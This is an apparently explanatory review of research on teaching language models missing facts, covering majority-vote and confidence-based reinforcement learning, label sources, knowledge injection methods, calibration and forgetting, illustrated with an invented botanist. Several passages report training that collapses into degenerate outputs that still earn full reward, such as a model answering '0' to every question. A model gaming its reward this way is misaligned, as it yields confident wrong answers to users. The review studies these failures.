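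In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) analyse a more general form of this update, which divides the reward by a constant β. A larger β keeps the model closer to its earlier behaviour (β is 1 in the example). A real training step moves the model only part of the way, but they prove that repeated steps take the initial favourite to a probability of 1, provided that it stays the favourite and each step makes it more probable. The proof holds whether or not the answer is correct.

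### Human annotation

An annotator who looks up Teodora Lisk in a biographical dictionary brings in information that the model may not have. The annotator can still misread the entry, find a different Teodora Lisk, or copy a mistake from the dictionary. A second annotator working independently would catch most of these errors, but not the dictionary's mistakes if both use the same one. If each annotator gets 4% of answers wrong, and rarely in the same way, they will disagree on about 8% of questions. A third person can settle those, which brings the total to about 2.08 lookups per question instead of one.

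*When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a paper on buying correct labels selectively, compared reinforcement learning on true labels, on labels from the model's own majority vote, and on majority-vote labels with the wrong ones masked. With all the majority-vote labels, performance improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. With the wrong ones masked, it was stable. A developer who can check answers but lacks the resources to research replacements could therefore drop the ones that fail. This should prevent much of the harm, but the model would still lack the knowledge needed to answer the dropped questions.

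### Retrieved documents

A search system can find passages about Lisk for much less than an annotator would cost, and a language model can turn them into question-answer pairs. A passage may be false, out of date, or about someone else with the same name. If it doesn't mention a birthplace, the model writing the pair may fill in "Vienna" from memory. That last error is the easiest to catch, because a program can check whether the answer appears in the passage.

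False passages are harder to detect. Comparing several documents helps only if they are independent, and ten websites that copied one mistake amount to a single source. Retrieval is also likely to return the same mistakes that misled the model. If the model's answer is "Vienna" because a popular website contains that error, a search for Lisk's birthplace may well return that website. He et al. count unlabelled text as an external source of rewards because it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A document can therefore correct a confident error, but a false document produces the same rewards as a true one.

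A second model can search the web to check each answer, though the developer has to decide what to do with doubtful cases. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (2026) uses such a checker to find false statements by language models. The checker counts partly true, vague and unverifiable claims as true, because its purpose is to find only clear falsehoods. A developer choosing training answers should instead reject any answer the checker can't confirm.

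### A stronger model

A larger "teacher" model can answer thousands of questions cheaply, but the student is also trained on the teacher's mistakes. The strongest models that Calderon and colleagues tested still failed on some Wikipedia facts, and questions on which a smaller model has high uncertainty will probably be harder. The teacher also won't have learned private facts.

Suppose a teacher answers 80% of the 350 questions selected from the invented pool correctly, and the student learns every answer it is given. The student's errors on these questions then fall from 250 to 70. But if the teacher is equally accurate throughout the list, 20 of the 70 errors are on questions the student used to get right. The student would now give all 70 wrong answers confidently, so measuring its uncertainty again would not find them.

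Asking the teacher the same question several times reveals which answers it is unsure of, but not the mistakes it makes consistently. A second teacher from a different model family is a better check, because Tan and colleagues found that two models rarely make the same consistent error. The developer could train only on answers that both teachers give, but this would remove many of the hardest questions. An annotator should also research a random sample, since checking 50 of the 350 answers would show roughly how many errors the student would learn.

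### Training on the majority vote

The model's own answers are the easiest to obtain, since they require only computation. *TTRL* (short for test-time reinforcement learning) trained models on test questions without using the correct answers (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). At each step, a model produces 64 answers to a question. The most common one becomes the label, and every answer that matches it gets a reward of 1. The labels can change as training changes the model.

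In mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems. On another competition set, a smaller model finished more than 20 points above the accuracy of its initial majority-vote labels, so it did more than learn to repeat them. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that depend more on knowledge, Qwen2.5-Math-7B fell from 29.1% to 27.7%, while five other models gained between 1.2 and 4.9 points.

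Zuo and colleagues explain how wrong labels can still be useful. Early in training on AIME, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that most differed from the wrong label too, and correctly received a reward of 0. This is less helpful for a missing fact. Suppose the model gives ten answers on Lisk's birthplace, all wrong: Vienna four times, Prague three times, Brno twice and Graz once. Six of the ten rewards are correct, but training still pushes the model towards Vienna. Penalising wrong answers helps only if the model gives the right one often enough to benefit.

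Average scores can also rise while accuracy falls on many individual questions. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked each problem through TTRL training for three models on two mathematics sets. The models could already solve 44.5% of the problems reliably, and training made them more consistent on these. They learned to solve only 0.7% from scratch, while accuracy fell on 21.6% that they could initially solve. With Llama-3.2-3B on MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of the problems even though the average score rose from 43.9% to 52.1%, so the gains on the other problems must have been larger, on average, than the losses.

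On the problems this model ended up getting wrong or doing worse on, the correct answer initially received about 58% of the votes. By the last third of training, it received almost none. Lin and colleagues found that the leading answer changes often early in training, and that once it stops changing, a wrong leading answer is rarely replaced. Their method gives less weight to questions whose leading answer keeps changing, gives small rewards to common minority answers, and skips some updates once a contested answer has settled. This reduced the share of problems that got worse for Llama from 60.2% to 28.0%, without using any correct labels.

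Taking more samples doesn't solve the problem. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two causes of a wrong label. The majority answer among the samples may differ by chance from the model's most probable answer, which more samples make less likely, or the most probable answer may itself be wrong. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, a majority vote is right about 25% of the time with 11 samples and only about 2% of the time with 101.

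Wang and colleagues also compared majority voting with a reward for low entropy, reporting accuracy at the end of training instead of at its best point. They used GPQA and the mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam:

| Model | GPQA: before | Majority vote | Low entropy | MMLU-Pro maths: before | Majority vote | Low entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.1% | 23.5% | Collapsed | 39.5% | 10.9% | 5.2% |
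| Qwen2.5-3B | 29.6% | 28.8% | 7.8% | 53.6% | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.3% | 36.9% | 33.5% | 72.4% | 76.1% | Collapsed |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.8% | 28.4% | 25.0% | 55.2% | 65.9% | 60.8% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.4% | 27.9% | 16.2% | 43.5% | Collapsed | 15.4% |

On MMLU-Pro, majority voting helped the two models that started with the highest accuracy and harmed the other three. This would be expected if majority voting reinforces the answers a model already tends to give. On GPQA, it changed accuracy by less than three points in either direction. Across the 30 combinations of model and test, including four mathematics sets, training collapsed three times with majority voting and 11 times with the low-entropy reward.

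Collapse can look like perfect agreement. In two examples from *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), Qwen2.5-3B worked out the correct answers to a chemistry question and a physics question but gave "0" as its final answer to both. By then it was giving the same answer in every sample, so it received the full reward.

### Rewarding confidence or low entropy

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) describes Intuitor, a method that rewards a model only for its "self-certainty", without comparing answers. Self-certainty is how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being spread evenly over the whole vocabulary, averaged over the response. Zhao, Kang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, sampling seven solutions to each. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% for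 training on the correct answers. The Intuitor model also improved more at programming than the one trained on correct answers. On the full MMLU-Pro exam, which covers many subjects, its score barely changed, from 37.7% to 37.9%, while the model trained on correct answers scored 40.3%.

Much of the early gain may come from the format of the answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, trained models with self-certainty and two entropy-based rewards, and found that performance generally rose for about 20 steps and then declined. For Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, they counted right answers with and without the required format:

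| Training steps | Right answer, right format | Right answer, any format |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but its own breakdown adds up to 261. After 20 steps, the model put its answers in the right format more often but solved no more problems than before. After 40, it had lost that formatting gain and solved fewer problems than at the start. Zhang and colleagues link the decline to overconfidence, since the models used fewer words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a change of mind.

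Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback* that longer training with Intuitor's reward raised self-certainty while accuracy on held-out mathematics problems fell to zero for both Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B. When they picked the best version of each model, Intuitor still improved the average over 12 benchmarks by 0.2 to 10.5 points. But a developer needs some questions with known answers to pick that version and know when to stop training.

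Their own method gives a response a positive reward only if it is more confident than at least three quarters of the others. It compares confidence at several points, from each response's most certain tokens to its least certain. The final versions of all three models improved by an average of 1.5 to 15.2 points. The reward still measures confidence relative to other responses, so it can't identify an error that the model makes confidently every time.

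He et al. compared majority voting with four confidence-based rewards on about 17,000 mathematics problems. How training failed depended on how the reward measured confidence. Rewarding the total probability of a response produced very short responses, because every extra token lowers that probability. Rewarding low average entropy produced repetition, because repeated text is easy to predict. Majority voting and self-certainty declined more slowly, but even with the most stable settings, majority voting collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

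Some methods reward each answer by the share of sampled answers that have the same meaning as it, which lowers semantic entropy directly. A developer who trains this way can't use semantic entropy to check whether the model has learned anything, because it will fall even if the model settles on a wrong answer.

### When the model's own answers are good enough

Self-generated targets work best for facts that the model already gets right more often than it gives any single wrong answer. If it gives the correct answer, "Varno", half the time, "Vienna" 30% of the time and "Prague" 20%, rewarding the most common answer raises "Varno" to 73% without anyone looking it up. This could fix many mild recall failures with little effort. It could also suit a developer with thousands of questions and no reference work, if the model is already right on most of them.

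According to *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), self-training should help as long as the majority answer is better than a single answer in each round. To fill gaps, this condition has to hold on each question, because average accuracy can rise while the model gets worse on some facts. The right answer must be more common than any one wrong answer at the start and remain so during training. If a wrong answer is more common at the start, repeated training will usually make the right one rarer.

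Selecting by uncertainty makes this condition less likely to hold. In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, the model's most common answer is correct for 600, so 60% of majority-vote labels would be right. The developer selects the 350 questions where the model is unsure in order to find gaps, and on those the most common answer is correct for only 100, or 29%. Training on the majority vote for these questions would strengthen 100 right answers and 250 wrong ones.

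An occasional correct answer doesn't make a fact suitable either. For the errors that Kim and colleagues recovered by rephrasing, the right answer typically appeared about 15% of the time. It could still win a vote if the wrong answers were widely scattered, but it would lose to a wrong answer given 30% of the time. Majority votes among answers the model gives after thinking may be better targets for training it to answer directly, though a developer would first need to test them against known answers.

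A stricter vote doesn't help much with uncertain facts either. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) applies strict criteria for agreement before treating a majority answer as correct, since a weak majority can amplify noise. On a list of uncertain facts, this would discard most of the questions and still accept confident errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks the answers with a tool, so a popular false answer may not win the vote. A calculation can often show whether a mathematical answer is correct, but checking a birthplace requires a document or a person, so the training target no longer comes from the model alone.

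Training on wrong majority answers doesn't always ruin a model. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 mathematics problems whose initial majority answers were almost all wrong. It soon settled on wrong answers to all 32, but still got better at other problems. Training stayed stable with 128 or fewer problems and collapsed with 512 or more. The researchers suggest that small sets change the model only locally. The improvement elsewhere is useful if the aim is better mathematical reasoning, but if the 32 questions had been about missing facts, the model would have ended up confidently wrong about every fact the developer wanted to teach it.

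In another experiment from the same paper, a model was trained on one problem at a time, with a reward for low entropy. Its most probable answer changed from wrong to right on two of the 25 problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, it became more certain of the answer it already favoured.

### Correct answers can still cause overconfidence

Checking a model's own answers before training on them avoids rewarding false ones, but it can still damage calibration. In STaR, a model generates solutions and then trains on those whose final answer is correct. *EpiCaR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained only on its successes becomes overconfident because it never learns what its failures look like.

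Their remedy also makes use of the wrong solutions. After the model has generated several solutions to each problem, every correct one becomes a training example for solving problems. Each solution, right or wrong, also becomes an example of a second task, in which the model reads it and says whether it is correct. The model trains on both tasks together, and the whole process runs three times. The model's confidence is

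c = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)),

where "yes" means that it judges its own answer correct. Yeom and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy, after grouping answers by confidence. A gap of 0 is perfect. On mathematics problems, the results included:

| Model | Accuracy: original | STaR | EpiCaR | Confidence gap: original | STaR | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 8.6% | 0.376 | 0.382 | 0.108 |
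| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 42.3% | 0.101 | 0.124 | 0.297 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 43.5% | 0.093 | 0.273 | 0.137 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 49.8% | 0.196 | 0.179 | 0.131 |

STaR doesn't always worsen calibration. It nearly tripled the confidence gap for Qwen-3-4B, but hardly changed it for Llama-3-3B and slightly reduced it for Qwen-3-8B. EpiCaR had a smaller gap than STaR for the larger models and a much bigger one for Qwen-3-1.7B. It also had a higher AUROC for all six models tested, meaning it was better at giving correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones. On a different set of mathematics problems, Qwen-3-8B's AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.72, but its confidence gap grew from 0.215 to 0.364. A developer could therefore use the model's confidence to rank its answers, but should recalibrate it on labelled questions before treating it as a probability.

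The experiments covered mathematics and programming, but a developer could build similar examples for facts. Once an annotator has found "Varno", the developer can use the model's old answer, "Vienna", as an example of an answer to reject. The developer must make sure training doesn't also raise the probability of "Vienna". Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026) deal with this risk in *Do I Really Know?*, where they train models to check their own factual answers. Each of their examples contains a first answer followed by a check. If the first answer is false, they leave its tokens out of the loss, so the model learns from the check without being trained to produce the false answer.

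## Turning a selected fact into usable knowledge

Suppose an annotator confirms that the botanist Teodora Lisk was born in Varno, and a developer trains the model on that sentence until the model completes it correctly every time. The model may still answer "Vienna" when asked which village Lisk came from. It may also fail to name anyone born in Varno, or to combine her birthplace with a second fact. How often these failures occur depends heavily on the form of the training data.

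### Why a memorised sentence is not enough

If the model is trained on only one sentence about Lisk, it can learn to produce "Varno" from the exact wording instead of from her name. In *KItCAT*, Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues (2026) argue that repeating identical text in every pass reinforces such accidental cues. When they trained a model on documents about invented companies, its loss on held-out questions reached its lowest point within seven passes and then rose sharply.

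Reversed questions fail for a different reason. Lisk's name comes first in the sentence, so the model is never trained to produce "Teodora Lisk" after "Varno". Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) describe this in *Knowledge-Instruct* as the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on "A is B" struggles to learn "B is A". They suggest that the problem is milder in pretraining because the text covers the same fact in many ways.

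A two-step question requires the model to find one fact and use it to look up another. If the model answers without writing out its reasoning, it has to do both steps inside the network, so the first fact must reach the layers that look up the second.

### The Knowing–Using Gap

*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (Dai, Rao and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem, which it calls the Knowing–Using Gap. The facts came from the biomedical and academic parts of the STaRK knowledge base. Before training, six Qwen and LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion parameters correctly answered at most 6% of sampled questions about these facts, so nearly all the facts were new to the models.

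The researchers turned each fact into a training question with a short answer, and tested the model on questions that combine facts. A chaining question uses the answer from one fact to find the next. For example, the model learned that the gene IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked it which drug targets the genes expressed in the embryo. An intersection question asks what two things have in common, such as which protein carries two given drugs.

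After 50 passes of LoRA training on 1,000 facts, every model recalled at least 97% of them. Accuracy on chaining questions was only 8% to 18% for the biomedical facts and 5% to 8% for the academic ones. Accuracy on intersection questions was much higher, at 77% to 98%, probably because the model has already learned to give the same answer for each drug separately. The chaining scores may be somewhat too low, because many genes are active in an embryo but only answers on a fixed list count as correct.

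Chaining accuracy improved when Dai and colleagues trained a fresh copy of the model on just the facts behind one question, reaching 30% to 33% with LoRA and 30% to 61% with full fine-tuning. With LoRA, models had memorised the facts after about ten passes, but those that learned to answer the chaining question needed about five or six more. A developer who stops training as soon as the model recalls "Varno" may stop before it can use the fact.

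### Where the fact sits in the network

To find out why the models failed, Dai and colleagues used a test called self-patching:

1. Run the model on a chaining question and save the hidden states of the tokens that name the first item, such as "embryo", at one layer.
2. Run the same question again, but overwrite the hidden states of those tokens at another layer with the saved ones.
3. Let the remaining layers finish, and check whether the answer is now correct.
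4. Repeat this for every pair of layers.

The patch only moves information the model has already computed, so if the answer becomes correct, the model probably had the necessary information but not in the right place.

Before a model had memorised the facts, patching rarely helped. Once it had, some patches produced the right answer even though the model still failed without them. Among LLaMA-3.1-8B runs that eventually learned to answer the chaining question, a patch fully restored the answer in 73% at the moment of memorisation, when the unpatched model succeeded in only 12%. With more training, patches worked between more pairs of layers, until the model needed no patch. In the unsuccessful runs, the number of working pairs stopped growing before the model reached that point. Dai and colleagues attribute this to the loss, which is close to zero once the model gives the trained answers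 and so drives almost no further change.

The most effective patches put hidden states from early or late layers into middle ones. The useful information is therefore present in early layers too, so the problem isn't simply that the model computes it too late. Dai and colleagues conclude that the middle layers do the multi-step work and that memorised facts often fail to reach them in a usable form. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (Ou, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports a related pattern in small models trained on invented people. The middle and deeper layers first learned to extract the facts, and the lower layers developed richer representations later.

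The table gives the results for the biomedical chaining questions. "Unrelated patch" means a hidden state from a different question.

| Model | Trained facts recalled | Chaining, no help | Reasoning in writing | Unrelated patch | Best patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 99.8% | 7.8% | 13.2% | 15.0% | 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.7% | 11.4% | 28.8% | 18.4% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.6% | 12.4% | 39.0% | 19.4% | 50.4% |

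The last column is an upper bound, because a question counts as solved if any pair of layers gives the right answer. The 3-billion-parameter model has 36 layers, which allows 1,296 attempts per question, compared with only one per layer for the unrelated patches. Some of the difference between the two columns could therefore be luck, but luck would not explain why the successful patches cluster in particular layers.

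The remedy that Dai and colleagues propose, LRSD, trains the middle layers to resemble the later ones. It adds a second term to the usual loss on the answer:

loss = answer loss + λ‖h_mid − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²,

where h_mid and h_late are the hidden states of the item's name halfway and three-quarters of the way through the network, and λ sets the strength of the new term. The method treats h_late as fixed, so training moves the middle state towards the late one. It needs no two-step training questions and no patching afterwards.

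With λ = 1, chaining accuracy rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. The two LLaMA models improved less, from 8.9% to 10.6% and from 13.2% to 15.7%. All four still recalled about 98% of the trained facts. These results are better evidence for the explanation than the best-patch scores because LRSD uses one fixed pair of layers. LRSD is a weak practical remedy, however, since the models still get more than four in five chaining questions wrong. Asking the ordinary 3-billion-parameter model to reason in two written steps worked better, at 28.8%.

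### Training on documents and paraphrases

The simplest way to teach a model from a document is continued pretraining on the raw text, but repeating the text is not enough. *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) collected 12,290 facts from Wikipedia's "Did you know" section and trained models on each one 1,000 times. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 1.9% of direct questions about these facts before training and 1.5% afterwards.

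The models trained on statements but had to answer questions, many of which partly reversed the original sentence, and this made the test harder. For example, one fact is that Kanye West first wrote the chorus of his song "Gold Digger" from a woman's perspective. The question gives the perspective and asks for the song, but the original sentence mentions the song first.

Paraphrasing adds variety to the training data: a language model rewrites each document many times, and the developer trains on the original and all the new versions. In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B on only 117 news articles, all more recent than its original training data, and tested it with 468 questions about them. Training on the raw articles improved accuracy modestly, and accuracy kept rising as the researchers added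 rewritten versions, up to 40 per article. Llama's own paraphrases worked as well as those by the much stronger GPT-4o, so a developer with private documents may not need to send them to another company.

Abonizio and colleagues also found that four different rewriting prompts worked better than a single paraphrasing prompt, and they attribute the gain to variety. However, without the prompt that asked for questions and answers, the other three did about as well as the single prompt, which suggests that the gain came from the questions. Some of it may come from generated questions that resemble the test questions.

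### Converting documents into questions and answers

Knowledge-Instruct, the method developed by Ovadia and colleagues, breaks documents into separate facts. A language model does the first five steps, and fixed templates do the last:

1. List the people, places and other entities in the document.
2. Extract every fact about each entity, then look twice more for missed ones.
3. Make sure each fact names its entity, so that "she was born in Varno" becomes "Teodora Lisk was born in Varno".
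4. Remove duplicates.
5. Paraphrase each fact, for instance five times.
6. Pair each paraphrase with a request such as "Tell me a fact about Teodora Lisk".

Because Varno is an entity too, the second step can produce a fact about the village, such as that Lisk was born there, which would give the model practice in the reverse direction. The developer then trains on these pairs together with general instructions, which should help the model stay able to hold a conversation.

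Converting documents into separate facts loses little information. GPT-4o answered 98.4% of the questions about a set of invented companies when it had the original documents, and 95.5% when it had only the extracted facts. Accuracy after training began to level off at about three paraphrases per fact. Abonizio and colleagues found that 40 versions still helped, perhaps because they rewrote whole articles, which can leave the wording of any one fact almost unchanged.

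When the training set is limited, adding paraphrases may also help more than adding questions. In *AutoDataBench* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote training questions for Talkie, a model pretrained only on text published before 1931. The best agent raised Talkie's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about later people and events from 39.1% to 60.6%, while data selected by human-designed rules raised it to 48.4%. In one run, this agent kept the same limit of 10,000 examples but switched from up to ten questions per source text to five questions plus paraphrases, and accuracy rose from 58.9% to 61.5%. This is only one comparison, and other details of the data may have changed too.

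### Corrupting the input

KItCAT, the method from Pulivarthi and colleagues, creates variety without writing any new text. In every pass, it replaces a random selection of input tokens with other tokens or a mask symbol, but leaves the targets alone. The loss is

−Σ log P(sₜ | s̃₁ … s̃ₜ₋₁),

where sₜ is the correct next token and s̃₁ … s̃ₜ₋₁ are the preceding tokens after corruption. For example, the model might see "Teodora Lisk was born lamp the village of" and still have to predict "Varno". In the next pass, different words change, so it can't rely on any exact sequence. Replacing 15% to 30% of the tokens worked best. At 50%, too little of the original sentence remains to learn from reliably.

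Both Ovadia and colleagues and Pulivarthi and colleagues used the questions about invented companies:

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B (Ovadia and colleagues) | Mistral-7B (Pulivarthi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 6.8% |
| Raw documents | 4.2% | 13.6% |
| Raw documents, masked inputs | Not tested | 27.6% |
| Paraphrased documents | 17.7% | 27.4% |
| New text about links between entities | 53.5% | 36.1% |
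| Paraphrased documents, masked inputs | Not tested | 43.4% |
| New text about links, masked inputs | Not tested | 53.1% |
| Knowledge-Instruct | 81.8% | Not tested |

The models, training settings and graders differ, so the two columns are not directly comparable. Within the second column, masking the raw documents worked as well as paraphrasing them and took 15% as much computation. Combining masking with new text worked best. The benefit of corruption depends on the model. Averaged over four sets of documents, the best version of KItCAT raised Mistral-7B's score from 17.6% with ordinary training to 27.7%, but raised Qwen3-14B's only from 17.8% to 19.9%.

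Knowledge-Instruct has a large lead in the first column, though its training examples look more like the test than documents do. On questions that combine several news articles, Llama scored 56.5% after Knowledge-Instruct and 45.0% after training on the raw articles, a much smaller difference than for the companies.

### One fact as a small training set

A developer who has confirmed Lisk's birthplace can use it to write several kinds of training example and keep other kinds for testing. The two-step examples below also need facts about Varno, in this case its river and district, which are invented.

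| Form | Used for training | Kept for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Teodora Lisk, a nineteenth-century botanist, was born in the village of Varno. | None |
| Paraphrases | Varno was the birthplace of the botanist Teodora Lisk. The botanist Teodora Lisk came from Varno. | None |
| Direct question | Where was Teodora Lisk born? Varno. | Which village did the botanist Lisk come from? |
| Reverse question | Which botanist was born in Varno? Teodora Lisk. | Can you name a scientist from Varno? |
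| Two-step question | Which river flows through Teodora Lisk's birthplace? She was born in Varno, which lies on the Sela. | In which district was Teodora Lisk born? |

The two-step answer names Varno before the river because written reasoning helped the models that Dai and colleagues tested. Training on this question could just teach the model to associate Lisk with the Sela, so only the held-back question tests whether it can use her birthplace. The developer should first check that the model knows which district Varno is in. If it doesn't, a wrong answer doesn't show whether it can use the new fact.

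Some facts will need more examples than others. Ou and colleagues found that models learned new facts about familiar people more easily than facts about entirely unfamiliar ones. A new fact about Darwin should therefore take less training than one about Lisk.

### Checking that the gap is closed

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark is a useful template because it tests each fact with a direct question, a paraphrase of it, a question about another detail in the same sentence, and a question that requires the model to combine the fact with older knowledge. A fifth type of question checks unrelated knowledge. Their best single model, Flan-T5-770M, reads text in both directions and was trained by filling in missing passages. It answered 46.1% of the direct questions, 33.3% of the paraphrased ones and 3.9% of those that required combining facts. A developer who used only the direct questions would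 greatly overestimate how much of this knowledge the model could use.

The developer should then repeat the uncertainty measurement on the held-back wordings. The developer now has the correct answer, so a program or a second model can also grade each sample. Grading is necessary because semantic entropy can also fall when the model settles on "Vienna" instead of "Varno". The fact passes only if the entropy is low and the answers are right. It may pass for direct questions but fail for reverse or two-step ones.

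A comparison group helps show whether training on the facts caused the improvement. A developer who has found 250 gaps could leave 25 of them, chosen at random, out of the training set. If the model also becomes more certain about those 25, the cause is something more general, such as practice with short answers.

### Stable answers and true answers

Komanduri, Afshar and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mechanistic Uncertainty in Large Language Models via Causal Robustness*, measured certainty inside the network, both before and after teaching models new facts. Their method first finds the word that most often comes out on top when they decode the last ten layers just before the model answers. It then pushes the hidden states towards or away from that word:

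h′ = h + α‖h‖v / ‖v‖,

where h is a hidden state, v is the direction associated with the word, and α is the size of the push relative to h. They increase α in steps of 0.01, in both directions, until the answer changes its meaning. The smallest push that changes it is the "causal robustness margin". A margin of 0.05 means that a push 5% as long as the hidden state was enough.

They used the Knowledge-Instruct procedure to train three models on Wikipedia facts about selected entities, and compared these with entities left out of training:

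| Model | Accuracy, trained entities | Margin, trained entities | Margin, other entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.1% → 55.4% | 0.042 → 0.060 | 0.043 → 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.0% → 32.8% | 0.031 → 0.049 | 0.030 → 0.046 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 6.1% → 43.0% | 0.012 → 0.019 | 0.015 → 0.013 |

Answers about the trained entities became more stable in all three models. For Llama, the margin rose from 0.040 to 0.072 on questions that went from wrong to right and fell slightly on questions that stayed wrong. One would expect this pattern if learning a fact makes the answer more robust. Qwen's results are less convincing because its answers about entities it had not trained on gained almost as much stability.

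Some wrong answers also became more stable. On questions about trained entities that the models still got wrong, the average margin rose from 0.030 to 0.040 for Qwen and from 0.011 to 0.015 for Gemma. A developer who looked only at the margin would have mistaken this for progress.

The measure is also poor at separating true answers from popular misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. Llama's wrong answers on TruthfulQA had an average margin of 0.137, nearly twice that of the correct answers it had just learned about the trained entities. The method for deciding when an answer had changed differed between the two sets of questions, so the exact ratio means little, but a false belief can clearly be very stable.

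The margin compares the model's answer only with its own answer after a push, never with the facts. If an annotator had copied "Vienna" from a faulty biographical dictionary, successful training would probably make "Vienna" more stable, just as it would "Varno".

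## How learning new facts damages old ones

Learning a new fact, such as Teodora Lisk's birthplace, may cause a model to forget one it already knew, such as Charles Darwin's birthplace. Most later work on this problem builds on an experiment by Gekhman and colleagues. They made fine-tuning sets of 6,142 questions covering 12 kinds of fact, such as where a person was born or who someone married. The sets differed in how many questions SliCK had graded Unknown, meaning that the model never answered them correctly in 170 attempts.

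They fine-tuned all the weights of PaLM 2-S on each set for 50 epochs (passes through the data), by which point the model answered every training question correctly. They also recorded its accuracy at "early stopping", the epoch with the best score on a separate development set, usually after 5 to 10 epochs. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so a model could do well only by using what it already knew, and a falling score meant that it had stopped producing some facts it had known.

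Training sets with more Unknown examples led to lower test accuracy, and longer training widened the difference. At early stopping, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the Unknown ones, and removing the Unknown ones from the set made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 epochs, models trained without them did much better. Unknown examples seem to do little harm until the model learns them. This is a problem for developers who want to fill gaps in a model's knowledge, because early stopping avoids the damage largely by preventing the model from learning the new facts.

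Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line formula to the results after every epoch:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned / all examples) − 8.3 × (Unknown examples learned / all examples).

The formula accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). When half of the training set is Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples should lower accuracy by half of 8.3, or about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy fell by that amount, from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. On seven other kinds of fact that never appeared in training, the coefficients were smaller (+3.2 and −3.0) but had the same signs, so learning where unfamiliar places are can also make a model worse at naming the founders of companies.

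### Which known facts to train on

In a second experiment, each training set contained examples from only one SliCK category. A third of the test questions were Unknown, so even a model that forgot nothing would score far below 100%.

| Training examples | All test facts, early stopping | All test facts, 50 epochs | HighlyKnown test facts, early stopping | HighlyKnown test facts, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
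| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 95.0% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 epochs on Unknown examples alone, the model got 44% of the HighlyKnown test facts wrong, although it had answered them correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning.

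Gekhman and colleagues unexpectedly found that training on MaybeKnown examples worked best. Most of the advantage over HighlyKnown examples came from higher accuracy on other MaybeKnown facts, which was 69.9% after training on MaybeKnown examples and 60.1% after training on HighlyKnown ones. Practice on facts that the model only sometimes recalls apparently helps it recall similar ones. Selecting by uncertainty also picks up facts like these, which the model already partly knows, and they are therefore good training material once someone has confirmed the answers.

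The experiment used a single model, because just grading the facts required generating more than 15 million answers. Repeating it with learning rates ten times higher and ten times lower led to the same conclusions.

### Freezing part of the network

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) treat the damage as forgetting, which continual-learning researchers have studied for decades. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts, and tested it on held-out HighlyKnown facts of the same four kinds, such as the country a place is in or the language of a book.

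Accuracy on the held-out facts rose to 93% in the first epoch or two, as the model learned the question format. It then dropped by about 15 points while the model learned the new facts, and levelled off once the model had learned nearly all of them. When Kaplan and colleagues left the Unknown facts out, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so the new facts caused the loss.

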